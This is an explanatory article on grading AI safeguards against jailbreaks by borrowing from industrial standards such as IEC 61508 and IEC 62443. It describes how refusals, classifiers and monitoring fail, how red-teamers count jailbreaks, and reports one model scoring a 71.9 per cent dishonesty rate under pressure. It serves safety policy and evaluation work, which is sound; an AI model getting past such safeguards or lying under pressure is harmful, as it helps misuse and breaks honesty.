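# Security levels graded by attacker capability as a model for AI safeguards against jailbreaks and misuse

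## Refusals, jailbreaks and two kinds of failure

A security level specifies how strong a protection must be in terms of the attacker it has to withstand. The idea comes from industrial control systems, the computers that run power grids, refineries and waterworks. The international standard IEC 62443 defines four levels for these systems, based on an attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. Engineers who build safety equipment, such as valves that shut off gas when the pressure gets too high, instead use the safety integrity levels of the standard IEC 61508. Each of these levels sets a range of tolerable rates of dangerous failure.

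A large AI model with knowledge of molecular biology or the ability to find flaws in software is useful to a vaccine laboratory or a network administrator, but also to someone who wants to make a pathogen or break into a hospital's computers. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop an AI system from helping with harm. Safeguards sometimes fail, and the field has no settled way of stating how much failure is acceptable. The two industrial scales are obvious places to look for one.

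### How safeguards work

The innermost safeguard is the model's own training. A model trained only to predict text has broad knowledge and no built-in reluctance to share it. Developers then train it on examples of dangerous requests paired with responses that politely decline, and on ratings of its responses by people or by other AI systems that follow written principles. After this training, the model declines many harmful requests, and each such response is called a refusal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, acknowledges in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), its report on current practice, that such training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. Later training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the safety training. Too much safety training also makes a model turn away ordinary medical questions.

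Because refusals are unreliable, developers put classifiers around the model. A classifier is an automated system, usually a smaller AI model, that estimates how likely a text is to break a rule. Input classifiers check the user's request, while output classifiers check the answer, often as the model is producing it, and can cut it off partway. A probe is a kind of classifier that needs less computation and reads the numerical activity inside the model instead of the text. The developer chooses the score at which the system blocks. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

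*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company made this trade for Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of its strongest model at the time. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, and made the margin wider than in any earlier release. Blocked requests go to a weaker model instead. The margin is there because no clear line separates harmful cybersecurity requests from legitimate ones. A companion post sorts requests into four groups, from ransomware, which Anthropic always means to block, to debugging, which it never means to block. Requests between these extremes are harder to classify. For example, a penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own systems, asks for much the same help as a criminal attacker would, and only the tester's identity and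 authorisation make the request legitimate. A classifier may be unable to determine either from the text of the request.

Developers also monitor for misuse that gets through. They keep records of conversations, run slower checks over them, pass doubtful cases to human reviewers and close the accounts of people they catch. In severe cases they can go to the police. They can also make the model stricter for users they suspect. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published shortly before the company released GPT-6 Astra, accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of requests.

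Access limits determine who may use which version of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September release covers one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra barriers in biology and cybersecurity. Only a small number of trusted partners received the previous generation's Mythos version. A developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a few supervised partners and adding more users as the safeguards prove effective. Most of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone can run a copy elsewhere and remove the safeguards.

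Developers stack these layers in the hope that one will work when another fails, as happened in a test from late 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares several configurations of the same OpenAI model, some with the biological safeguards switched off. With the classifiers disabled, an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biological screening, although earlier models tested in the same way had refused. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout, so the public would probably not have noticed that one layer was largely missing. After SecureBio reported the lapse, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request on the task.

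### Jailbreaks and how testers count them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In Anthropic's classification, the mildest jailbreaks only get into the safety margin, where the blocked answers are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak obtains specific content that the developer meant to withhold. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though the cut-off for "most" varies by study.

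Universal jailbreaks worry developers more than other kinds because causing serious harm takes sustained work. Someone trying to make a weapon has dozens of questions, and each answer raises new ones, so a jailbreak that works only once is of little use to them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, Davies (2025) likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information. He distinguishes this from a one-off case in which a model produces something toxic.

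Davies's team had broken the safeguards of every model it had tried. It needed about ten minutes for one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Davies attributes this progress mainly to targeted investment by the companies and only slightly to models getting smarter. He calls time a rough metric, and it varied widely by type of misuse. On one model, the team took about five hours to get past the safeguards for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories.

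The more common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a given attack gets answered. If a tester applies one attack to 200 harmful requests and gets harmful answers to 30 of them, the attack success rate is 15 per cent. Companies often publish the share of requests refused instead. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves 8.5 and 41 per cent unrefused, but the true success rates may be lower, since an answer that is not a refusal can still be useless to an attacker. OpenAI offers the figure as evidence about the model's training, and the classifiers are a further barrier.

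The phrase "a given attack" matters because an average across attacks can hide one that works. Suppose a tester tries 20 attacks on 100 requests each. Nineteen get no answers, and the twentieth gets 90. The average success rate over all 2,000 attempts is 4.5 per cent, but anyone who has the twentieth attack can get answers to 90 per cent of the requests and has no reason to use the other nineteen.

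### Failures that happen and failures that somebody finds

A relay, which is an electrically operated switch, can eventually stick as its contacts wear. The failure is accidental, and it doesn't show anyone how to make other relays stick. An engineer can test a thousand relays, count the failures and predict fairly well how many of the next thousand will stick in a year, as long as heat, load and maintenance stay about the same.

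AI safeguards also fail this way, without an attacker. A model can misjudge the purpose of a clumsily worded question about cleaning products and include something in the answer that it should have left out. A classifier can score a dangerous request just below the blocking threshold. The lapse that SecureBio caught is another example, in which a new version of the model lacked refusals that earlier versions had shown. These failures have a rate in the same sense as the relay's, and a developer can measure it by sampling ordinary conversations, grading the answers and counting the failures.

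A jailbreak is a failure that someone deliberately searched for. The attacker assumes the safeguard has a weakness, revises each attempt based on the response, and keeps whatever works. A safeguard's failure rate in ordinary use is poor evidence of how long that search will take, because ordinary users aren't looking for weaknesses. Once someone finds a jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the search. Davies's team needed only ten minutes for its easier model because it could use a jailbreak that someone else had already published.

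Developers distinguish between the two kinds of failure, though not always by name. Anthropic notes that classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content and that users can also deliberately trick them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests with challenging prompts in a chapter on model safety and jailbreak tests in a separate chapter on robustness.

In practice the two kinds of failure are harder to separate than those chapter headings suggest. OpenAI, summarising the same model's results, groups difficult requests from real use with requests from red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. It also mentions conversations where the risk comes from the context and no single request is openly harmful. In those, an innocent user and a careful attacker might well send the same words. Someone who gets a harmful answer by accident can also save the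 prompt, try it on other questions and post it. A record of one bad answer is therefore often not enough to tell which kind of failure it was, because that depends on how the person came to get the answer.

The distinction matters most for what counts as evidence. A developer can estimate how often accidents happen from a representative sample of ordinary use, but to learn how well a safeguard withstands deliberate attack, it needs testers who try to get around it and a record of their skill, time and access. The Frontier Model Forum reports that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have, so that the estimate errs on the side of caution.

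### Why the requirement needs a unit

There is not yet a standard unit for how good a safeguard must be, comparable to tonnes for the strength of a bridge. The candidate measures can give conflicting results for the same model.

A requirement could set a maximum failure rate, such as one harmful request answered in a thousand. It could instead name an attacker the system must withstand, such as a novice with a free weekend or a funded team with six months. Davies's hours are a crude step towards this second kind of requirement. A third option is to limit how much the attacker gains. The usual term for this is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. A jailbreak that yields only what a search engine would have yielded provides no uplift, however often it works.

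Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks combines what a jailbreak gives an attacker with how easily an attacker could obtain and use it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to model the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Their models use the effort it takes to get around a safeguard and experts' estimates of how many people might try and what resources and patience they would have.

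Without an agreed measure of failure, people can look at the same screenshots and disagree about whether a safeguard failed. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and obtained useful information on explosives, chemistry and other subjects. Anthropic replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful assistance. The hacker may be right if failure means answering any question the model should have declined, while Anthropic may be right if it means providing uplift. Davies describes a larger version of the same confusion, in which models look very easy to break on social media and very hard to break in some company papers. He attributes this partly to companies focusing on a narrow set of misuse requests, while people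 online post whatever they can get.

None of this would matter much if some safeguard had no known weaknesses, because everyone could demand that one. Anthropic's June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance. Its stated aim was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to catch successful ones through monitoring, for which it keeps customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic has an interest in a standard short of perfection, but the record of Davies's team, which works for a government, also suggests that perfect resistance is out of reach. Any strong model released to the public will have weaknesses that are already known or will soon be found.

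Developers face that decision first. Many use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". In September 2026 OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. That judgement may have been right, but "sufficiently" does not specify an amount, and an outsider who reads that the model refuses 91.5 per cent of test requests cannot tell from that figure whether 85 per cent would have been too low.

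Outside evaluators are limited partly by time. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, delivered preliminary findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and the model came out on 17 November. If an evaluator finds no way through the safeguards in such a period, that is evidence about attackers with similar skill, access and time. It is much less clear how the safeguards would hold up against an attacker with a year to work, and reporting only a "pass" would hide that uncertainty.

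Governments have begun to ask developers to account for their practices. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework explaining how its practices line up with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. But Anthropic wrote at the end of June 2026 that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. A US export-control order prompted by one reported bypass had led the company to withdraw Claude Fable 5 from all users for nearly three weeks.

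## The case for a tolerable failure rate

A limit on the failure rate allows a protection to fail sometimes, but only so often, so a single reported bypass would not necessarily breach it. Safety engineers have worked this way for decades. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of its standard IEC 61508 in 1998, and the edition now in force is *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The standard mainly concerns systems whose failure could hurt people or damage the environment. Ladkin (2008) explains that the British Health and Safety Executive uses the standard to measure whether a system's risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", the level English law requires.

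### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Engineers begin by listing the hazards, or potential sources of harm, in a plant or machine. For each hazard, they estimate how often it will arise, how likely it is to cause harm, and how bad the harm could be. They usually assume the worst case, according to the book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, because they can seldom work out how likely each possible loss is. Then they compare the risk with the level they will accept. If it is too high, they redesign the plant to avoid what risk they can and add safety functions to deal with the rest.

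A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. Meany's *Functional Safety and Industry 4.0* gives the example of a machine with a guard door. A sensor detects that the door is open, a controller processes the signal, and a motor drive cuts the power before a hand can reach the moving parts. The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to this whole chain, so an excellent sensor does not by itself secure a rating if the controller is poor.

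How reliable the chain has to be is a matter of arithmetic. Take a function that acts only rarely, such as an emergency shut-off. Each occasion on which it has to act is a demand. The automation company Omron reproduces the IEC's own explanation in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, and the core of it is one line:

hazard rate = demand rate × average probability of failure on demand

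Suppose the ordinary controls of a gas vessel let the pressure climb too high about once in five years, and only a shut-off valve can then prevent an explosion. The owner decides to tolerate one explosion in 2,000 years. The valve faces 0.2 demands a year, and the tolerable hazard rate is 0.0005 a year. Dividing 0.0005 by 0.2 gives 0.0025, so the valve, together with its sensor and controller, may fail on at most one demand in 400, which is a SIL 2 requirement.

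The probability is an average because a valve that sits idle for years can seize without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore test it at intervals, and the length of the interval goes into the calculation. PR electronics and itemis, two companies that serve this industry, publish the same bands for the four levels:

| Level | Low demand: dangerous failures per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
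|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The right-hand column is for functions that operate often or continuously, such as one that limits a robot's speed while people are near it. For these functions, the rate of dangerous failure per hour is itself the hazard rate. One failure in a billion hours is one in about 114,000 years.

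The IEC allows no failure target below the bottom of the SIL 4 bands for any single system. It regards those figures as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. It leaves the choice of level for each function to industry committees, who know the consequences of an accident in their field.

### What the numbers cover

Nobody measures a good part of what can go wrong, although the bands look like measurements. Safety engineers separate random hardware failures, which come from wear and tear, from systematic failures, which the ILO Encyclopaedia traces to errors in specification and design. Meany writes that a systematic weakness is present in every unit produced and that only a design change removes it. If the right circumstances arise, the failure is certain. He counts all software errors as systematic. An engineer can learn a failure rate by testing a thousand relays,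 but not by testing a thousand copies of a program, because copies with the same bug will all fail on the same input.

The IEC accepts that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", so it prescribes ways of working instead, which get stricter as the level rises. For example, developers plan and document each stage and have sufficiently independent people review the results. A company that has met every requirement may claim the target failure rate for the whole function, including its software. The claim rests on industry's experience that such careful work produces safe systems. "SIL 3 software" is therefore software written and checked as SIL 3 requires, whether or not anyone has shown by testing that it fails less than once in a thousand demands.

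Refusal training and classifiers are software too, and a model's weights don't wear out, so under the IEC's division every harmful answer is a systematic failure. The randomness needed to give refusals a failure rate has to come from elsewhere. Users phrase their requests in countless ways, and most chatbots choose their words partly by chance, so a model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. A failure rate over a sample of requests is valid, but it describes both the model and the people asking, so it can change when different people start asking, even if the model stays the same.

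### Where the standard assumes that failures do not adapt

IEC 61508 implicitly assumes that failures do not adapt, because the calculation multiplies the demand rate by the average probability that the protection fails on demand. Engineers estimate the demand rate from experience, which works only if the future resembles the past. They use the same average probability of failure for every demand, whatever caused it. The IEC's explanation also requires that whatever produces the demands be adequately independent of the protection. If one broken pressure gauge both gives the ordinary controls a false reading and prevents the shut-off from detecting the problem, the product will be too low.

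An intruder can invalidate these estimates. The chapter on cybersecurity describes a reactor that overheats no more than once a year in normal operation but that a malicious intruder could overheat daily. In the example of the gas vessel, daily demands on a valve that still failed one time in 400 would produce an explosion roughly every 13 months, whereas the owner had agreed to one in 2,000 years. An intruder could also block the sensor, in which case the valve would fail on every demand and the one-in-400 figure would no longer apply. Meany makes the same point about software. A program that is 99.99 per cent free of bugs will normally cause no safety problem, but a hacker will try to make the system encounter the other 0.01 per cent every time.

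The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 briefly addresses malice. Engineers must consider "malevolent or unauthorised action" when they analyse hazards. If they find such action reasonably foreseeable, they should analyse the security threats, and if they identify threats, they should analyse the system's vulnerabilities to specify security requirements. The IEC refers them to another of its standards, IEC 62443, for guidance. The scope of IEC 61508 expressly excludes precautions that might keep unauthorised people from damaging a safety system. The chapter concludes that the standard requires no specific action to improve security.

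That is a division of labour more than an oversight. Siemens' *Managing Your Risk* states that safety evaluations assume effective security measures are already in place. The OPC Foundation, which publishes communication standards for industrial equipment, similarly says that its own safety specification can be meaningfully applied only if the risk from malicious attacks has been adequately reduced. A SIL therefore depends on security measures that somebody else has to provide.

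Voting on the third edition ended on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition keeps the same division, with no binding requirements on malicious action outside the hazard analysis. A new provision in the draft that BSI, the British standards body, opened for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* sorts AI software into three classes. The standard applies as it stands to class I, and to class II only together with a further technical specification. For class III, it offers a SIL only for the hardware that runs the software. It would be hard to argue that a chatbot's refusals belong in class I.

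### Why a rate is attractive for AI

These problems don't rule out a tolerable failure rate for AI safeguards, even if IEC 61508 as a whole fits them badly. A limit of one harmful answer in 1,000 is more specific than OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimized", which gives no amount. A regulator could write that limit into a licence, two companies could run the same test on two models, and an auditor could repeat a company's test to see whether the result differs. Industrial engineers value the SIL scale for much the same reason. Risktec's *Cyber-security meets functional safety* calls SILs "very precisely defined" and describes the security levels of IEC 62443 as much more subjective, both in how people define them and in how they choose between them.

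A failure rate can also be linked to harm, at least on paper, by the same steps as for the gas vessel. Suppose people send a model 10,000 requests a year for help with some weapon, and one answer in 1,000 would lead to a serious attack. Without safeguards, there would be ten attacks a year. If society will tolerate one attack a century, the safeguards may fail on at most one request in 1,000. Both starting figures are invented, and the real ones may be off by a factor of a hundred. But a developer that releases a model as "safe enough" has already made assumptions like these, and an explicit calculation lets other people challenge them. This seems to be the best argument for the approach, better than any claim that the resulting number is right.

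The case for a tolerable failure rate is strongest for accidental failures. If a limit on the rate were agreed beforehand, a lapse like the one SecureBio caught in GPT-6.2 Astra would block the release without a debate over whether it was serious.

### How many prompts a claim takes

A claim about a failure rate needs a large enough sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. When n is large enough to make that chance 5 per cent or less, a tester who sees no failures can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p. For a rate of 1 in 20, the smallest such n is 59, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. Dividing three by the rate gives the approximate sample size, so it takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure to support a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 300,000 for 1 in 100,000, the lower limit of the SIL 4 range.

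These figures assume that the model never fails during testing. A single failure raises the number of tests needed from 59 to 93, and from 3,000 to about 4,700. A measured rate below the limit also doesn't establish that the true rate is below it. A model that answers 4 out of 100 harmful prompts has a measured rate under 1 in 20, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as 9 per cent.

Sending 300,000 prompts to a model is cheap, but judging the answers may be expensive. Experts who spent two minutes on each answer would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years for one person. An automated grader is faster but makes mistakes, and if it overlooks a third of the harmful answers, the tester will report a failure rate that is a third too low.

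The calculation depends heavily on the prompts being independent. If a tester writes 30 questions and rewords each one a hundred times, the resulting 3,000 prompts provide an amount of evidence much closer to that of 30 independent prompts than 3,000. The prompts must also be a fair sample of whatever the claim is about. If every question openly states a wish to kill people, a clean run supports a claim only about users who openly state that wish.

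Hardware engineers can establish very low failure rates without running a system hundreds of thousands of times, because they can measure the failure rates of its parts and combine them. An AI developer might be able to do the same if the safeguards meet the IEC's condition of independence. If the model answers 1 harmful request in 20 and a classifier misses 1 in 50, the two together let through 1 in 1,000, provided that their failures are independent. If every phrasing that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, the combined rate is 1 in 50. Two systems trained on similar text may well fail on the same requests.

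### Grades and thresholds in use

AILuminate, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the closest thing to a public grading scale of this kind. Its main benchmark, Safety v1.0, covers twelve categories of hazard and has over 24,000 prompts in each language, half public for practice and half private for the official test. A set of AI evaluators judges a system's responses, and the share that violates the benchmark's rules determines which of five grades the system receives.

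Four of the grades depend on how a system compares with a reference that MLCommons builds from two open-weight models, according to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. These did best on the benchmark among models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A system is Very Good if it gives fewer than half as many violating responses as the reference, Good if it gives between half and one and a half times as many, Fair if it gives more than one and a half times as many, and Poor if it gives more than three times as many. If the reference fails on 2 per cent of prompts, for example, Good runs from 1 to 3 per cent and Poor starts above 6 per cent. The top grade, Excellent, has a fixed limit and requires a rate of violating responses below 0.1 per cent.

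This meets the demand for comparability very well but barely meets the demand for a link to harm. "Good" means competitive with other products on the market, and nobody derived it from a tolerable number of injuries. If the reference system improved, a model's grade would fall even though the model had not changed. The benchmark also tests only one request and one response at a time, so it cannot measure harm that builds up over a conversation.

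MLCommons has a separate draft benchmark for jailbreaks, version 0.5, which measures how far a system's safety rating falls below its ordinary level under adversarial prompts. All 39 models tested did worse under attack than without it. In the text-only version, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system earned Excellent and three earned Very Good. MLCommons withheld the systems' names, as it does for benchmarks still in development, so buyers cannot yet use these grades to choose between products.

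xAI (2025), the maker of the Grok models, has also tried a fixed limit. Its December 2025 framework made release conditional on "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The company measured this on an internal set of permitted and restricted questions in biology and chemistry that it developed with SecureBio. It set no such limit for cyberattacks, where it relied on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests.

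One in 20 is 0.05, which falls inside the SIL 1 band for low-demand functions, but the match is loose. A SIL is derived from a tolerable frequency of accidents, and xAI named none. A SIL also requires following all the process rules. And a popular chatbot is hardly a low-demand system. If it received 1,000 restricted queries a day and answered 1 in 20, it would give about two forbidden answers an hour, while the SIL 1 limit for continuous operation is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Most of those answers would hurt nobody, so they wouldn't count as dangerous failures in the IEC's sense. Converting an answer rate into a safety level would therefore require at least an estimate of how often the answers lead to harm.

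The framework's second numerical limit was a dishonesty rate below 50 per cent on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. xAI had first published both limits in August 2025. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, whose model card reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. xAI argued in the card that the model was weaker than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Anyone could see that the figure was over the limit, as advocates of numerical thresholds promise, but the limit did not stop the release.

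Critics found a more basic gap in xAI's 1-in-20 criterion, which did not specify whether the restricted queries included jailbreaks. The same model could easily pass on plain questions and fail badly on disguised ones. The criterion also set no sample size or confidence level, so a test of 59 questions without a failure would have satisfied it just as a test of 3,000 would.

By June 2026, xAI had dropped the number. Its new framework's rules for accepting risk refer instead to risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" (xAI, 2026). In the passage on cyberattacks, xAI now mentions testing its models against both public and non-public jailbreak methods, but it sets no pass mark for those tests.

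## How IEC 62443 grades security by attacker

xAI never specified who would be sending the restricted queries in its 1-in-20 test. In IEC 62443 that question comes first. Each security level (SL) describes the accidents or attackers a control system has to withstand, and a list of technical requirements follows from the description.

### From ISA99 to the current standard

The International Society of Automation (ISA), an American professional body, set up the ISA99 committee in 2002 to write security standards for industrial control systems. According to ISASecure, the society's certification programme, three trends had made these systems easier to attack. Plants had switched from proprietary equipment to off-the-shelf products such as Windows, they had connected their control networks to other networks inside and outside the company, and the "means, resources, skills and motivation" of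 attackers had grown. These four attributes now define the security levels.

The committee first considered using the security standards for office computers but found them insufficient. One problem is that ordinary IT security measures can make a plant lose essential functions, including its emergency procedures (IEC, 2013, part 3-3). Locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible on a payroll system, but on a control panel it could prevent an operator from shutting down a reactor.

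The ISA99 committee published its first standard in 2007, according to *Status of the 62443 Standards*, a post from ISA's cybersecurity alliance, ISAGCA. The committee began working more closely with the IEC around 2010, and ISA and the IEC now publish largely identical texts under their own names. Three parts matter most for the security levels. Part 3-2 (2020) explains how to choose a level, part 3-3 (2013) lists what a whole system needs at each level, and part 4-2 (2019) does the same for single components. All three are still in their first editions, with second editions in preparation. In December 2025, ISA published a technical report that builds on the existing requirements and advises plant owners on day-to-day security.

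### Four levels and four attributes

The table follows the wording in ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles*, a white paper on the series.

| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
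| SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

SL 1 covers only mistakes, such as a technician loading the right program onto the wrong controller. A guide for PLCnext, an industrial control platform made by Phoenix Contact, marks means, resources and skills as "n/a" at this level and lists carelessness as the nearest thing to a motive. Deliberate attacks begin at SL 2, so the scale has only three grades of attacker, and an SL 1 rating does not mean a product can resist hackers.

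SL 1 overlaps considerably with ordinary safety engineering. Jens Braband of Siemens compared the two for railways in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017). He counts 41 requirements for SL 1 in part 3-3. Railway safety standards directly cover more than half of them, and about another quarter are already good practice in the industry. He concludes that any system with a safety integrity level should also meet the SL 1 requirements. Beyond that, he finds no simple match between security levels and safety integrity levels. A separate IEC report, TR 63069, covers using the two together.

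SL 3 and SL 4 attackers have the same means and skills and differ only in resources and motivation. The definitions give no figures, so "moderate resources" might mean ten thousand dollars or a million. Suppliers clarify the levels with examples. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, for instance, describes the SL 2 attacker as an isolated individual.

### What a 2026 draft would change

The main recent change to the levels stems from the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. CEN-CENELEC (2025), which represents two of Europe's standards bodies, described work to adapt the IEC 62443 series to the act. The resulting draft amendment to part 4-2, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), keeps the four levels and their attributes but weakens the assurance they offer. The existing wording offers "protection against"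 a violation, whereas a level in the draft "reduces at minimum the risk of misuse" by the same kinds of people.

The draft also redefines a security level as a "set of security measures that supports a degree of risk reduction". The earlier texts, as Braband quotes them, defined it as a measure of confidence that a system is "free from vulnerabilities" and works as intended. The new definition is a smaller claim and easier to defend, since an auditor can confirm that a measure is in place but can hardly confirm that a system has no vulnerabilities.

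The draft was open for comment until 5 June 2026, according to a preview from SIST (2026), the Slovenian standards institute. The preview carries a warning that the text is not yet a European Standard. DIN, the German standards body, began a project for the German version on 17 July.

### Zones, conduits and three kinds of level

A plant's owner divides the control system into zones, which are groups of equipment that need the same protection. A level is set for each zone, not for the plant as a whole. A conduit is a group of communication channels that connects zones and has its own security requirements. Braband explains in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) that every device, program and operator belongs to exactly one zone. A virtual private network can serve as the conduit between two safety zones that need the same protection. Zones with different needs may require a filter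 or a one-way data link.

Under part 3-2, published in the United States by ISA (2020), the owner then assesses the risk to each zone and conduit and sets the level each one needs, called the target level. The capability level is the highest level a product can provide when correctly installed and configured. The achieved level is the level a zone actually has once everything is in place. All three use the same scale, but "SL 3" on a data sheet refers only to the product's capability, not to the security of the plant.

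Each of these levels is really a list of seven numbers, known as a vector, with one number for each of the standard's seven foundational requirements. The IEC's summary of the series gives (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3) as an example. That vector might suit the controllers of a chemical plant's mixing tanks, if the owner fears sabotage by people who know control systems but has no secret recipes to protect. Suppose the owner already has a controller that falls short on the first requirement:

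| Foundational requirement | What it covers | Zone's target | Controller's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Establishing who or what is connecting | 3 | 2 |
| Use control | Limiting what each user may do | 3 | 3 |
| System integrity | Preventing unauthorised changes | 3 | 3 |
| Data confidentiality | Keeping information from outsiders | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | Separating networks and limiting traffic | 2 | 2 |
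| Timely response to events | Reporting violations and acting on them | 1 | 1 |
| Resource availability | Keeping essential functions running | 3 | 3 |

The shortfall comes from the way people log in. In CENELEC's draft, a level 1 component must identify and authenticate its human users, but they may share an account. At level 2 each person needs a separate identity, and at level 3 each also needs a second factor, such as a one-time code. This controller gives each person a personal password but does not support a second factor, so its login meets level 2 but not level 3.

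The owner doesn't have to replace the controller. The IEC allows compensating countermeasures, which are protections elsewhere in the system that supply what a component lacks. The owner could route every connection through a gateway that asks for the code, and lock the cabinet so nobody can plug in directly. If these measures cover every way of logging in and the owner documents them, the zone can achieve level 3 with a level 2 controller. If a contractor later attached a modem that bypassed the gateway, the achieved level would drop to 2, but the target and the controller's capability would stay the same.

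Seven numbers describe a zone better than a single number, but they make zones harder to compare. Four levels for each of seven requirements give 16,384 possible vectors, or 78,125 if the owner may also choose level 0, meaning no requirement. Many of these vectors cannot be ranked against each other. For example, a zone with a 3 for integrity and a 1 for availability is neither more nor less secure overall than a zone with those numbers reversed.

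### A level is a list of measures

An SL 3 rating doesn't require a system to have survived an attack by skilled people with moderate resources. According to the IEC, designers use the requirements in part 3-3 "as a checklist". They look up everything the target level calls for, and an assessor determines the achieved level by checking the finished design for completeness. This check isn't based on the description of the attacker, which the committee used to decide which measures belong at each level and the owner uses to choose a target.

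The measures don't always become stricter as the level rises. The login rules in CENELEC's draft are the same at levels 3 and 4, so any extra protection against an attacker with extended resources and high motivation, rather than moderate amounts of both, has to come from other requirements. A system can also have every measure on the list and still be open to a much weaker attacker than its level describes. If the gateway's login software has an undiscovered flaw, an attacker who finds it may not need moderate resources or special knowledge of control systems to exploit it.

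Part 4-1, on secure development, calls for suppliers to do vulnerability and penetration testing on their own products, and the draft amendment to part 4-2 sorts such tests into three grades. The first consists mostly of automated scans by a tester who isn't logged in, the second adds scans by one who is, and only the third includes manual penetration testing. The grades are defined by test activities, not by the attacker skills, resources and motivation that distinguish SL 3 from SL 4.

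Checking a product against a list of requirements has advantages over testing it by attack. Suppliers know what to build, and two assessors of the same product should reach the same answer. A companion document on evaluation, CENELEC's *CLC/IEC TS 62443-6-2:2025* (2025), is meant to make assessments repeatable in this way. Braband also considers the standardised set of requirements a great advantage, since railways could adopt it without writing their own.

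### Schemes that test by attack

The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT products such as smart cards, base a product's result on how hard it is to attack. Evaluators try to break the product and score each attack by its "attack potential", which covers the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment that the attack requires. In version 3.1 of the evaluation method, an attack scores 24 in total if it takes two months (7 points) and requires an expert (6), restricted design information (3), moderately difficult access (4) and specialised equipment (4).

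A total below 10 counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and anything above 24 as Beyond High. The lowest-scoring successful attack determines the result. If the easiest way into a smart card scores 24, the card withstands attackers with Moderate potential but not High. A card that a layman could break in an afternoon with public information and ordinary tools would fail even the lowest grade, no matter how many security features it had.

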